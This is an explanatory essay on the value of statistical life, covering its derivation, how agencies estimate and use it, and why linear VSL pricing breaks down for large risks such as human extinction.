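# Why the value of statistical life cannot be multiplied up to price human extinction

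## What the value of statistical life measures

The value of statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their own risk of death. At a VSL of $10 million, a person pays one dollar for each one-in-ten-million cut in the chance of dying. Governments use the VSL in benefit-cost analysis, which compares the gains and costs of a proposed rule in money, to estimate what a safer road or cleaner air is worth to the people who get it. Some writers on catastrophic risk have multiplied the VSL by the number of people alive to put a price on human extinction. Whether that makes sense depends on what the VSL measures.

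*Mortality Risk Valuation*, a page the US Environmental Protection Agency wrote for the public, gives a simple example. Each of 100,000 people says how much they would pay to cut their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000, and the average answer is $100. Together they would pay $10 million (100,000 × $100), and the expected number of deaths that year would fall by one (100,000 × 1/100,000), so the value of statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS 2021) reaches the same figure with 10,000 people who each pay $1,000 to cut their risk by 1 in 10,000.

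The life is called "statistical" because one death fewer is an average, and nobody knows in advance whose death it would have been. If the 100,000 risks are independent of one another, there is a 37 per cent chance that the programme saves no one, a 37 per cent chance that it saves exactly one person and a 26 per cent chance that it saves more. Each person pays $100 for a slightly better chance of living through the year. EPA has proposed replacing "value of statistical life" with "value of mortality risk reduction", measured in dollars per one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of death, because the old name suggests a price on individual lives. A VSL of $10 million is equivalent to $10 per person in those units.

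The name invites several misreadings. The VSL does not measure the worth of a particular person. A community will often spend far more than $10 million to reach one trapped miner, which is consistent with the VSL but not explained by it. The VSL also does not measure what anyone would pay to escape certain death. Few people have $10 million, and a person's willingness to pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death does not show how much they would pay to avoid certain death.

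The value of statistical life (VSL) does not measure lost earnings, although government economists for much of the twentieth century valued a death by the income the person would have earned. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a median American wage of $24.43 an hour before tax. Forty years of full-time work at that wage come to about $2 million before discounting, while the document's central VSL is $14.1 million. Retired people, who have no earnings to lose, also pay for safety.

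### The two-state model

Economists derive the VSL from a model with two states of the world, alive and dead. A person has wealth w and a probability p of dying during the period, usually a year. Write u(w) for the utility (the level of wellbeing) that the person gets from that wealth if alive, and v(w) for the utility of the same wealth if dead. The second term looks odd at first. It stands for bequest utility, the value that the person, while alive and making choices, places on the money left behind at death. Someone with young children may care a great deal about what the estate contains, and someone with no heirs may not care at all. Expected utility weights each state by its probability:

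EU = (1 − p)·u(w) + p·v(w)

Now lower p by a very small amount, and take away just enough money to put expected utility back where it started. The VSL is the ratio of the money to the change in risk:

VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p)·u′(w) + p·v′(w)]

The numerator is how much better it is, in utility, to be alive with wealth w than to be dead and leave w behind. The denominator is the expected marginal utility of money. It is the average of u′(w), the extra utility from one more dollar if the person lives, and v′(w), the extra utility from one more dollar in the estate if the person dies, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Dividing the numerator by the denominator converts the difference in utility into dollars.

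Suppose a person has a 1 per cent chance of dying this year. Utility is scaled so that one more dollar adds 1 unit if the person lives and 0.2 units, as a bequest, if the person dies. The denominator is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.992. If the gap in utility between living and dying is 9.92 million units, the VSL is $10 million. Cutting the risk by 1 in 100,000 then adds 99.2 units of expected utility, and each dollar paid reduces it by 0.992 units, so the person will pay about $100. This calculation works because paying $100 barely changes the value of a dollar to the person. The $10 million is a rate at the person's present wealth, and it doesn't show whether the person could pay that sum.

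Economists usually assume that life is better than death at any given wealth, that an extra dollar matters more to the living than as a bequest, and that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Under these assumptions, the VSL rises with wealth, because a richer person has more to lose by dying and values an extra dollar less. It also rises with the person's existing risk of death, because money is worth less to someone who is less likely to live to spend it. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect.

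Two further quantities come out of the same model. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to have a stated risk reduction. Compensation demanded, which economists call willingness to accept, is the least a person would take to bear a stated added risk. For a risk change of size r, willingness to pay (WTP) and compensation demanded (C) solve these two equations:

(1 − p + r)·u(w − WTP) + (p − r)·v(w − WTP) = (1 − p)·u(w) + p·v(w)

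(1 − p − r)·u(w + C) + (p + r)·v(w + C) = (1 − p)·u(w) + p·v(w)

In both equations, the right-hand side is expected utility before anything changes, and WTP or C is the sum of money that leaves the person neither better nor worse off. As r shrinks towards zero, WTP/r and C/r both approach the VSL, so the same number can be used for risks removed and risks added, as long as the risks are tiny.

### Where the idea came from, and how economists estimate the rate

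Jacques Drèze, a Belgian economist, set out this reasoning in 1962, in a French operations research journal that few English-speaking economists read. The American economist Thomas Schelling reached the question independently in 1968, in an essay called *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. Schelling observed that strangers will send money for a sick six-year-old's operation, but few people are moved when hospitals decline for lack of a tax and a few more patients die each year. He argued that people can value the second kind of loss as consumers, by asking what a small reduction in risk is worth to them. In 1971, E. J. Mishan grounded the idea in welfare economics. He rejected lost earnings as a measure because economists value every other good by what the people affected would pay or accept. In 1974, Michael Jones-Lee worked out how the amount people would pay varies with the size of a change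 in their probability of death.

The rate is harder to estimate than to define because survival is not sold separately, so economists look for markets where it is bundled with something else. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) names job choices and consumer purchases as private decisions in which preventing injury and death plays a significant part. Most of the evidence comes from jobs. Suppose two jobs are identical except that each year one carries an extra 1 in 25,000 risk of death and pays $400 more. Workers who are just willing to take the riskier job are trading risk for money at a rate of $400 × 25,000, or $10 million per statistical life. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so researchers use regressions on thousands of workers to separate the premium for risk from the effects of education, region, union membership and other factors.

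The alternative is to ask people directly. In contingent valuation surveys, also called stated preference surveys, researchers describe a product or programme that would lower respondents' risk and ask what they would pay for it. These surveys can include people who are too old to work and cover risks that don't arise in any job. But respondents spend no real money, and many have trouble telling one small probability from another.

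Both methods rely on data about small risks. Workers in the American wage studies typically face a chance of between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 10,000 of dying on the job in a given year. Surveys use somewhat larger risks. In a study in Ontario published in 2002, Alan Krupnick and colleagues offered respondents reductions of 1 in 1,000 and 5 in 1,000, spread over ten years. The rules that agencies evaluate change risks by similar amounts, and EPA estimates that its own regulations reduce risks by up to 1 in 1,000 a year.

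Even within that range, the estimates vary widely. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024), an appendix to the agency's guidelines for economic analysis, lists the 26 estimates behind its default figure, 21 from labour markets and five from surveys. They range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million in 2022 dollars. The agency fits a statistical distribution to them and uses its mean, $10.7 million. The standard deviation is $7.2 million, and all five survey estimates fall below the mean. The studies appeared between 1974 and 1991, and EPA acknowledges that the wage estimates may contain considerable measurement error and may reflect outdated preferences.

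A rate estimated from one kind of risk also may not apply to another. The same appendix lists eight features that affect how people perceive a risk, including whether it is voluntary, controllable, man-made, and ordinary or catastrophic. Workplace accidents are more voluntary than polluted air, and they are not catastrophic in the way a pandemic is. EPA accepts that applying a VSL from one such category to another may introduce bias, but its Science Advisory Board found enough evidence for only two adjustments to the main estimates, for the timing of the risk and for growth in income. The official figure for clean air is therefore based largely on workplace accidents, and analysts use it because they have nothing clearly better.

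### The values that US agencies use now

Federal agencies are not required to use a single VSL. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues guidance to agencies on analysing regulations, called Circular A-4. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB rescinded the 2023 version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. The 2003 version cites academic estimates of $1 million to $10 million and leaves the choice to each agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million, on a page that took effect on 20 March 2026.

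| Agency | Central VSL | Price level | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | $10.7 million | 2022 dollars | 26 studies from 1974 to 1991, adjusted for inflation |
| Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | Base year 2025 | 2013 guidance, adjusted for inflation and real income |
| HHS, in Kearsley | $14.1 million for 2026 (range $6.6 million to $21.5 million) | 2025 dollars | A 2016 literature review, adjusted for inflation and real income |

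Dates explain only part of the gap between EPA and the other two. For 2022, the year of EPA's prices, the Department of Transportation used $12.5 million. Some of the rest comes from the treatment of income, because EPA adjusts its default figure only for inflation, whereas the other two departments also raise theirs as real incomes grow. HHS assumes an income elasticity of 1.0, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in income raises the VSL by 1 per cent, and on that basis Kearsley projects a central value of $15.6 million for 2035. The HHS range matters as much as its midpoint, since the high estimate is more than three times the low one even for the small and familiar risks on which the evidence is best.

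Agencies generally apply one figure to everyone, whatever their age or income. The Consumer Product Safety Commission made an exception in April 2024, when it adopted guidance that set the VSL for people under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult value, in its sensitivity analyses. It withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the commission objected that the doubling rested on four surveys, half of them from outside the United States, and that the value of a small change in risk would halve on a person's eighteenth birthday. It also objected that the doubling gave the appearance of inflating benefits to justify regulation. The objection about evidence is stronger than this one about motive, and a researcher who co-wrote the work behind the doubling had told the commission that the ratio was uncertain.

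A larger change at EPA concerns whether to use the VSL at all. On 12 January 2026 the agency issued a rule on emissions from gas turbines. Its economic analysis, EPA (2026), estimates the cost of compliance and describes the health effects of nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide in a separate chapter. Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution’s Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments* quotes the key sentence: "The EPA is no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". PM2.5 is fine particulate matter, which contributes to heart and lung disease. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) reports that the agency said it stopped because its earlier estimates gave the public false precision.

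EPA also put no money value on health benefits when it later repealed limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. The National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) describes two challenges to that repeal, filed in March 2026 in the federal appeals court in Washington. The outcome matters because fewer deaths from ozone and fine particles have made up most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades, according to *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a rebuttal from the economics research institute Resources for the Future.

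Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul our air* (2026), an opinion article opposed to the change, reports that EPA cited uncertainty about the VSL as one of its reasons, and argues that the agency's established methods already allowed for that uncertainty. EPA has not withdrawn its VSL figure. Its public page, which it last updated two weeks after the turbine rule, still recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars for any analysis that puts a value on reduced mortality.

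The dispute is over risks that are small for each person and strike people separately, because economists measured the rate under those conditions. An event that could kill every human meets neither condition. At the HHS value, a one-in-ten chance of death would be priced at $1.41 million per person, which is more than most people own, and if everyone faced that risk, no unaffected people could help pay. This leaves open what people would give up to remove a large risk that everyone faces at once, or what they would demand in return for bearing it.

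## Testing whether a risk reduction is small enough for a linear price

The linear price of a risk reduction is the VSL multiplied by the size of the reduction. Almost anyone could pay that price for a reduction of 1 in 100,000, but few people could pay it for a reduction of 1 in 10. Somewhere between those sizes, the linear price stops being a good estimate of what people would pay.

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, governments were weighing the cost of lockdowns against the deaths they would prevent. At $10 million per statistical life, preventing 100,000 American deaths was worth $1 trillion, or nearly 5 per cent of the country's annual output, and projections of deaths without any controls ran as high as 2.2 million. In *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, the economist James Hammitt (2020) asked whether the usual rate was too high for risks of that size. He found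 that the linear price stays close to willingness to pay until the payment takes a large share of the person's resources, after which the error grows quickly.

### Why the average rate falls

People will pay more for a larger risk reduction, but not in proportion. In Hammitt's main example, a person with $60,000 pays $992 for a first reduction of 1 in 10,000. His formula gives about $190 for the hundredth reduction of the same size. The average rate, which is willingness to pay divided by the size of the reduction, therefore falls as the reduction grows.

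Most of the fall comes from the wealth effect. Each payment leaves the payer poorer, so the next dollar comes from something that matters more, such as rent instead of restaurant meals. A poorer person also has slightly less to lose by dying. The wealth elasticity of VSL, which is the percentage change in VSL when wealth changes by 1 per cent, captures both influences. If a person gives up a fifth of their wealth, their VSL falls by a fifth at an elasticity of one and by about half at an elasticity of three (0.8³ = 0.51).

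The risk effect accounts for the rest. It is the reverse of the dead-anyway effect, which Hammitt credits to a 1996 article by John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser. Someone who has just bought a better chance of survival is more likely to live to spend their remaining money, so they are less willing to give it up.

The strength of the dead-anyway effect depends on how much people care about bequests. Take a person whose chance of surviving the year drops from 99 per cent to 50 per cent. If money left to heirs is worth nothing to this person, the VSL rises from $10 million to $19.8 million, because each dollar is now about half as likely to be useful. If a dollar left to heirs is worth a fifth as much as a dollar held while alive, the VSL rises to about $16.5 million. If the two are worth the same, the VSL stays at $10 million.

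There is some evidence that money matters less in the worse state. In *Utility Functions That Depend on Health Status*, Viscusi and Evans estimated that a job injury lowers both a worker's wellbeing and the value of extra income to that worker. But an injured worker can still spend money, so the finding supports an assumption about bequests only indirectly.

### From two effects to one formula

Hammitt combined the two effects in a formula for willingness to pay. Let s be the probability of surviving the year, which is 1 − p in the two-state model. With u again for utility in life and v for utility as a bequest, the VSL is:

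V(s, w) = [u(w) − v(w)] / [s·u′(w) + (1 − s)·v′(w)]

Start with the risk effect. Suppose survival rises from s0 to s0 + d while wealth stays the same. The numerator does not change. The denominator grows, because more weight falls on u′(w), which is larger than v′(w). The VSL falls furthest when an extra dollar of bequest has no value, so that v′(w) = 0. Everything except the survival probabilities then cancels:

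V(s0 + d, w) / V(s0, w) = s0 / (s0 + d)

Hammitt uses this extreme case, which gives the strongest possible risk effect and the lowest possible predicted payment.

For the wealth effect, hold survival constant and let wealth fall from w0 to w. If the wealth elasticity is γ (the Greek letter gamma), the VSL changes by a factor of (w/w0)^γ. Multiplying the starting VSL, V0, by both factors gives the VSL at any point along the way:

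V = V0 · [s0/(s0 + d)] · (w/w0)^γ

Now suppose the person buys the whole reduction in tiny slices and pays the current VSL for each one. Let w(d) be the wealth that remains after a total reduction of d. It falls at a rate equal to the current VSL:

w′(d) = −V0 · [s0/(s0 + d)] · [w(d)/w0]^γ

This equation is easiest to solve when γ = 1. Dividing both sides by w(d) gives:

w′(d)/w(d) = −(s0·V0/w0) · 1/(s0 + d)

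The left-hand side is the slope of ln w(d), where ln is the natural logarithm, and 1/(s0 + d) is the slope of ln(s0 + d). Adding up the slices from zero to d therefore gives:

ln[w(d)/w0] = −(s0·V0/w0) · ln(1 + d/s0)

Taking exponentials gives the wealth that remains:

w(d) = w0 / (1 + d/s0)^(s0·V0/w0)

Willingness to pay is w0 − w(d). The formula is correct in the journal version, but Hammitt's June 2020 working paper misprints a division as a multiplication, which would imply that buying safety makes people richer.

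Suppose a person with a VSL of $10 million, wealth of $60,000 and a 1 per cent chance of dying this year can remove the whole risk. The exponent is 0.99 × 10,000,000/60,000 = 165, and 1 + d/s0 is 1.0101. Raising 1.0101 to the power 165 gives about 5.25, so the person would keep $60,000/5.25, or about $11,400, and pay about $48,600, compared with a linear price of $100,000.

In the same example, the purchase lowers the VSL by 1 per cent through the risk effect and by 81 per cent through the wealth effect. Together they leave it at about $1.9 million. The risk effect becomes important only when the reduction is large compared with the baseline chance of survival. For example, raising survival from 50 to 60 per cent lowers the VSL by up to 17 per cent before the person has paid anything.

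For any other elasticity, Hammitt's solution simplifies to:

w(d) = w0 · [1 + (γ − 1)·(s0·V0/w0)·ln(1 + d/s0)]^(−1/(γ − 1))

The formulas also accept a negative d, which stands for an added risk, but compensation for added risks raises problems of its own.

### The payments that the formula predicts

Hammitt's calculations use wealth of $60,000, about the median annual income of an American household. The table shows what the person would pay, with the average rate in millions of dollars in brackets. When baseline survival is 0.5, the starting VSL is $19.8 million because of the dead-anyway effect.

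| Baseline survival | Risk reduction | Linear price | Payment, elasticity of 1 | Payment, elasticity of 3 | Payment, elasticity of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $992 (9.92) | $976 (9.76) | $925 (9.25) |
| 0.99 | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,210 (9.21) | $8,040 (8.04) | $5,810 (5.81) |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $48,600 (4.86) | $31,100 (3.11) | $15,900 (1.59) |
| 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 | $1,980 | $1,950 (19.5) | $1,890 (18.9) | $1,710 (17.1) |
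| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | $19,800 | $16,900 (16.9) | $13,400 (13.4) | $8,520 (8.52) |
| 0.5 | 1 in 100 | $198,000 | $57,700 (5.77) | $38,100 (3.81) | $18,900 (1.89) |
| 0.5 | 1 in 10 | $1.98 million | $60,000 (0.60) | $52,300 (0.52) | $27,800 (0.28) |

At an elasticity of one, the average rate falls slowly at first. A person with baseline survival of 0.99 pays 15 per cent of their wealth for a reduction of 1 in 1,000, an average rate 8 per cent below the VSL. The rate falls to half the VSL only when the reduction reaches 1 in 100, for which the person pays 81 per cent of their wealth. Economists often warn that the VSL applies only to very small changes in risk. In this model, the VSL remains a close approximation for reductions somewhat larger than those in the wage studies, but it greatly overstates the rate people would pay when the payment would take most of their wealth.

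In the last row, the payment at an elasticity of one is the whole $60,000 the person owns. The average rate is therefore $60,000 divided by 0.1, or $600,000. This rate depends on the person's wealth and almost not at all on the starting VSL. Halving the VSL would leave the payment the same to the nearest dollar.

Hammitt doubts some of these results. He writes that a household with $60,000 might manage to spend $9,000 on a risk reduction of 1 in 1,000, but that spending $48,000 to remove a risk of 1 in 100 seems implausible. American households with incomes near that level spend about $54,000 a year, including $18,600 on housing and $7,200 on food. The money left after the $48,000 payment would not cover the housing. Payments may become hard to afford at smaller risk reductions than he suggests. Harvard Center for Health Decision Science's *Valuing COVID Mortality Risks* notes that people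 report being willing to pay $1,000 for a reduction of 1 in 10,000, but that most would struggle to pay $10,000 for a reduction of 1 in 1,000.

A higher elasticity would lower the payments, so it matters which column of the table is realistic. Surveys that compare richer and poorer respondents usually find income elasticities below 1, and many estimates are below 0.5. Reviews that pool wage studies generally find values between 0.5 and 1.0. Few researchers have data on wealth, but a Swiss study that inferred it from tax payments found wealth elasticities of 0.90 and 0.96. Comparisons over time produce higher estimates. The growth in American workers' VSL between 1940 and 1980 implies an elasticity of 1.5 to 2.0, and surveys in the Chinese city of Chengdu in 2005 and 2016 imply 3.0. Both estimates attribute the whole rise in the VSL to income, although much else changed in both places.

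On this evidence, an elasticity of one is reasonable, three is at the high end, and ten is far above anything researchers have found. Elasticities below one make the predicted payments larger. At 0.5, the formula gives about $58,200 for a reduction of 1 in 100.

A theoretical argument supports higher elasticities. Under common assumptions, the wealth elasticity of VSL is greater than relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly people avoid gambles with their money. Many estimates of relative risk aversion are above five. Hammitt's working paper therefore concluded that the elasticity was above one and could be much larger. The journal version drops that conclusion and notes that the theoretical result can fail when people can choose how much they work.

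The estimates in every column come from comparing people with different incomes, or one population at different dates. None comes from observing people who give up four-fifths of their money at once, which is the situation the formula has to describe for a reduction of 1 in 100. The elasticity could rise steeply as a person gives up more money, for instance if people refuse to spend more than a fixed share of their budget on health and safety. Someone with $60,000 who will spend at most 20 per cent of it on safety would pay no more than $12,000, however large the risk reduction.

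Large payments also create risks, because people with less money spend less on protecting themselves. Hammitt cites an estimate by the economist W. Kip Viscusi that people spend roughly a tenth of each extra dollar on reducing their risk of death. At a VSL of $10 million, this implies one additional death for every $100 million of lost income. A person who pays about $9,200 to reduce one risk by 1 in 1,000 therefore adds about 0.09 in 1,000 to their other risks. Hammitt's formula gives the payment for the net reduction, so an analyst should subtract the added risk from the original reduction before using the formula.

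### A working test

A simpler version of the formula is accurate enough for most purposes. When d is small compared with s0, ln(1 + d/s0) is close to d/s0, and the baseline survival probability cancels out. With an elasticity of one, the result depends on a single number:

x = d·V0/w0

payment ≈ w0·(1 − e^−x)

Here x is the linear price as a share of the person's resources. For small x, 1 − e^−x is close to x − x²/2, so the linear price is too high by a fraction of about x/2. A linear price of 10 per cent of someone's resources is therefore about 5 per cent too high.

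The approximation reproduces Hammitt's results for a baseline survival of 0.99. For risk reductions of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, x is 0.017, 0.17 and 1.67, and the payments are $992, $9,211 and $48,667. By the x/2 rule, the linear price is 0.8 per cent too high for the smallest reduction and 8.3 per cent too high for the middle one. The full formula gives 0.8 and 8.6 per cent. The rule fails for the largest reduction, where it gives an error of 83 per cent but the linear price is more than double the payment. Once x exceeds about 0.5, it is better to calculate w0(1 − e^−x) directly.

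The approximation leaves out the risk effect, which amounts to assuming that an extra dollar is worth as much in the estate as in life. Hammitt's formula makes this effect as strong as possible, so the true payment should lie between the two results. At low baseline risk they are almost identical, as with $48,667 and $48,600 here.

For an elasticity other than one, the error for small x is about γx/2. An analyst who accepts a 5 per cent error can use the linear price when it is at most a tenth of a person's resources if the elasticity is one, and at most a thirtieth if the elasticity is three. For a person with resources of $60,000 and a VSL of $10 million, those limits correspond to risk reductions of 6 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000.

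An error of that size is small compared with the uncertainty in the VSL. HHS's high estimate, $21.5 million, is 52 per cent above its central one. At an elasticity of one, the linear price becomes 52 per cent too high only when it reaches about nine-tenths of the person's resources. Below that point, the choice of VSL can change the price more than correcting for the size of the risk does.

The VSL and the resources used in the test must belong to the same person. If the elasticity is one, someone with $20,000 has a third of the VSL of someone with $60,000, so x is the same for both. Giving the poorer person the average VSL would make x three times too large.

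### A year's income or a lifetime's

Hammitt uses $60,000 for w0 because it is close to median household income and lies between two measures of median household wealth, $95,000 in total and $30,000 without home equity. People have to pay year after year to reduce a continuing risk, such as air pollution, mostly out of income, but they could also draw on savings to reduce a one-off risk. If they could also borrow against future earnings, they could pay far more, and w0 would be closer to lifetime wealth. Forty years at the median wage bring in about $2 million, and using that figure instead of $60,000 divides x by about 33.

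The table below applies the test to a clean-air rule that lowers each person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, complete protection from a pandemic that would kill 2.2 million Americans (an average risk of about 7 in 1,000), and the removal of a one-in-ten risk of death. All three cases assume a VSL of $10 million and an elasticity of one.

| Risk reduction | Linear price | Payment if w0 is $60,000 | Payment if w0 is $2 million |
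|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-air rule, 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $99.92 (x = 0.0017) | $100 (x = 0.00005) |
| Pandemic, 7 in 1,000 | $70,000 | $41,300 (x = 1.17) | $68,800 (x = 0.035) |
| One-in-ten risk | $1 million | $60,000 (x = 16.7) | $787,000 (x = 0.5) |

For the clean-air rule, the linear price is at most 8 cents too high, so agencies make almost no error when they multiply the VSL by small risk changes. In the pandemic case, the error depends on w0, the amount people can spend. The linear price is 69 per cent too high if they can spend only a year's income, but less than 2 per cent too high if they can spend a lifetime's income.

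Removing a one-in-ten risk is worth thirteen times as much using the lifetime earnings figure as using the annual one. The payment also depends on whether future earnings are discounted. Discounting the forty years of earnings at 3 per cent a year reduces them from $2 million to about $1.2 million, and reduces the payment from $787,000 to about $670,000.

The right choice of w0 depends on how people are supposed to pay, so an analyst should state this before quoting a price for a large reduction. A figure based on a year's income describes what people could pay now, while one based on lifetime earnings describes what they would pay if they could spread the cost over the rest of their lives. Few lenders, however, would advance anyone hundreds of thousands of dollars against future wages.

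The elasticity also has to match the choice of w0. Most estimates come from comparing people whose incomes differ year after year, so they fit a lasting loss of income better than a one-year loss. Hammitt shows the difference with a two-period model, in which the periods are the current year and the rest of life. A one-year loss makes money scarcer that year but hardly affects the value of survival, which consists mostly of later years. A permanent loss also makes those later years worse, so it lowers the VSL more.

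In Hammitt's model, the elasticity for a permanent loss is relative risk aversion plus c·u′(c)/u(c), where c is consumption in a year. For a temporary loss, the second term is divided by 1 + t, where t is the number of years the person can expect to live after this one. With a VSL of $10 million, annual consumption of $60,000 and forty more years of life, the second term is about 0.25 for a permanent loss. If the elasticity for a permanent loss is 1.0, the elasticity for a temporary loss is about 0.76. Using 0.76 in his formula raises the payment for a reduction of 1 in 100 from $48,600 to about $53,000. People who must pay out of one year's income without borrowing would give up an even larger share of it than his table shows.

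### Calculations with other utility functions

Hammitt starts from the elasticity of the VSL and doesn't need to specify a utility function. Other economists specify one and calculate the payment from it. *Policy Challenges of the Heterogeneity of the Value of Statistical Life* (Viscusi, 2010) includes an example of a risk change too large for the ordinary VSL. According to Hammitt, Viscusi assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of income and that bequests have no value. The person in the example has an income of $27,200, a VSL of $7 million and a baseline risk of 1 in 1,000.

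This person would pay $5,825, more than a fifth of their income, to remove nine-tenths of that risk. The linear price is $6,300, so the average rate is about 8 per cent below the VSL. The working test gives $5,620 for the same inputs, which is 11 per cent below the linear price. By either estimate, someone can spend a fifth of their income before the linear price is far too high.

In a 2020 working paper, Diego Cardoso and Ricardo Dahis calculated what social distancing was worth to Americans. They assumed constant relative risk aversion, meaning that people at every income are equally averse to gambling a given share of it. Hammitt reports that their average rate was 9 per cent below the VSL when relative risk aversion was 1, and 15 per cent below when it was 1.4. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the average risk reduction he gives, which is almost 4 in 100,000. The linear price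 of such a reduction is about $400, and for a year's income of $60,000 the gap under the test is a third of 1 per cent. A gap of 9 per cent would require a linear price of about a fifth of a person's resources.

These calculations agree with Hammitt's partly because they are nearly the same. When utility is logarithmic and bequests have no value, the elasticity of the VSL in the one-period model is slightly above 1 (1.004 with Viscusi's numbers). With relative risk aversion of 1.4, the elasticity is slightly above 1.4. The agreement confirms the mathematics but isn't separate evidence about how people behave.

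Another pandemic estimate shows how much the inputs matter. Robert Hall, Charles Jones and Peter Klenow calculated that the average American would give up more than a third of a year's consumption to remove a risk of 8 in 1,000, and almost a fifth to remove a risk of 3 in 1,000. With Hammitt's VSL and annual consumption of $60,000, the working test gives 74 and 39 per cent. Lowering the VSL from 167 to 85 times annual consumption and raising the elasticity to three would bring Hammitt's formula into line with both estimates.

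Economists have begun to build the correction into their methods. In *Calculating the economic value of non-marginal mortality risk reductions* (2024), Cardoso and Dahis derive expressions for valuing large reductions and warn that the usual multiplication is inaccurate for them because it holds the VSL constant. In *The Economic Value of Avoidable Mortality*, a paper for the World Bank's Healthy Longevity Initiative, Chang, Stevens and colleagues, including Cardoso, find the same fault in existing valuations of deaths worldwide, which do not allow for the lower value of each further reduction in risk.

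## Pricing an added risk instead of a removed one

A person can't pay more than they own to remove a risk. But when they are asked to bear a new one, such as a chemical plant next door, the relevant sum is the compensation they would demand, which their wealth doesn't limit because someone else provides the money. For tiny risks, this compensation is almost the same as willingness to pay, but for large ones it grows much faster than the risk and can become infinite even when the person would very likely survive.

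Weinstein, Shepard and Pliskin (1980), in *The Economic Value of Changing Mortality Probabilities*, concluded from a similar model that there is no unique value per life saved, because the value depends on the starting risk as well as the size of the change. In experiments with ordinary goods, such as basketball tickets, people also ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Economists disagree about whether that gap reflects attachment to possessions or confusion about the experiment. The gap for large risks of death requires neither explanation, because it appears in the two-state model, which assumes that people are perfectly consistent.

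### Why no sum may be enough

In the two-state model, compensation has to return expected utility to its level before the added risk. If bequests have no value, the equation for compensation demanded reduces to:

(1 − p − r)·u(w + C) = (1 − p)·u(w)

The right-hand side is the person's present chance of survival multiplied by the utility of their present wealth. On the left-hand side, the added risk r lowers the chance of survival and the money C raises the utility of surviving.

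Now suppose that utility has a ceiling, U, which no amount of money can lift it above. The left-hand side can never exceed (1 − p − r)·U. If r is large enough to push that product below the right-hand side, no value of C solves the equation. The cut-off, r*, is the risk at which the two sides are equal:

r* = (1 − p)·[1 − u(w)/U]

The term in square brackets is the share of the maximum utility that the person still lacks. For someone with a 1 per cent chance of dying this year whose utility is already 90 per cent of the maximum, the cut-off is 0.99 × 0.1, or 9.9 per cent. Unlimited money would raise this person's utility by a ninth, and an added risk of 9.9 per cent would cancel that gain. The person would therefore refuse any sum for an added risk of 10 per cent, even though they would still have an 89 per cent chance of surviving the year.

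If people valued bequests, the cut-off would be higher, because money left to heirs would compensate them a little even for dying. Assuming that bequests have no value is extreme for most risks, but it suits extinction, which leaves no heirs. If utility has no upper limit, every risk short of certain death has a finite price, though that price may exceed the world's wealth.

### Hammitt's formula with a negative risk reduction

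Hammitt's formula for w(d) allows d to be negative, but his table covers only risk reductions. The formula can also give the compensation for an added risk, using the same wealth of $60,000, VSL of $10 million and baseline survival probability of 0.99. For an added risk of 1 per cent, d is −0.01 and 1 + d/s0 is 0.9899. With an elasticity of one, the exponent is again 165, and 0.9899 to the power 165 is 0.187. The person needs wealth of $60,000/0.187, or about $320,000, to be as well off as before, so the compensation is about $260,000. The same person would pay $48,600 to remove a risk of that size. The linear price, $10 million times 0.01, is $100,000.

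| Added risk | Linear price | Compensation, elasticity of 0.5 | Compensation, elasticity of 1 | Compensation, elasticity of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,004 | $1,008 | $1,026 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $10,400 | $10,900 | $13,500 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $143,000 | $260,000 | No sum is enough |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $5.7 million | $2.6 trillion | No sum is enough |

The $2.6 trillion figure comes from repeatedly doubling the person's wealth. At an elasticity of one, each doubling compensates for about 0.4 per cent of added risk, so a 10 per cent risk requires about 25 doublings.

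At an elasticity of three, the compensation becomes infinite. The formula contains the term 1 + 2 × 165 × ln(1 + d/s0), which falls to zero when the added risk reaches 0.2995 per cent. The person would accept about $276,000 for a risk of 0.29 per cent and would refuse any sum for a risk of 0.3 per cent. For any constant elasticity γ above one, the cut-off is:

r* = s0·[1 − e^(−w0/((γ − 1)·s0·V0))]

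When the cut-off is small, it is close to w0/[(γ − 1)·V0], which here is $60,000/(2 × $10 million), or 0.3 per cent. A constant elasticity above one implies a ceiling on utility, so this is the cut-off from the two-state model in another form. The assumption is strong, because with these inputs it implies that someone with $60,000 already has 99.7 per cent of the maximum utility that money could bring.

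Much of this depends on using a single year's income for w0. Setting w0 to $2 million, roughly a lifetime's earnings, raises the cut-off at an elasticity of three from 0.3 to 9.5 per cent. It also lowers the compensation for an added risk of 10 per cent, at an elasticity of one, from $2.6 trillion to $1.4 million. The lifetime figure is the better choice here because people who receive a large sum can easily save it and spend it over the rest of their lives, whereas people who have to pay for safety may be unable to borrow against future wages.

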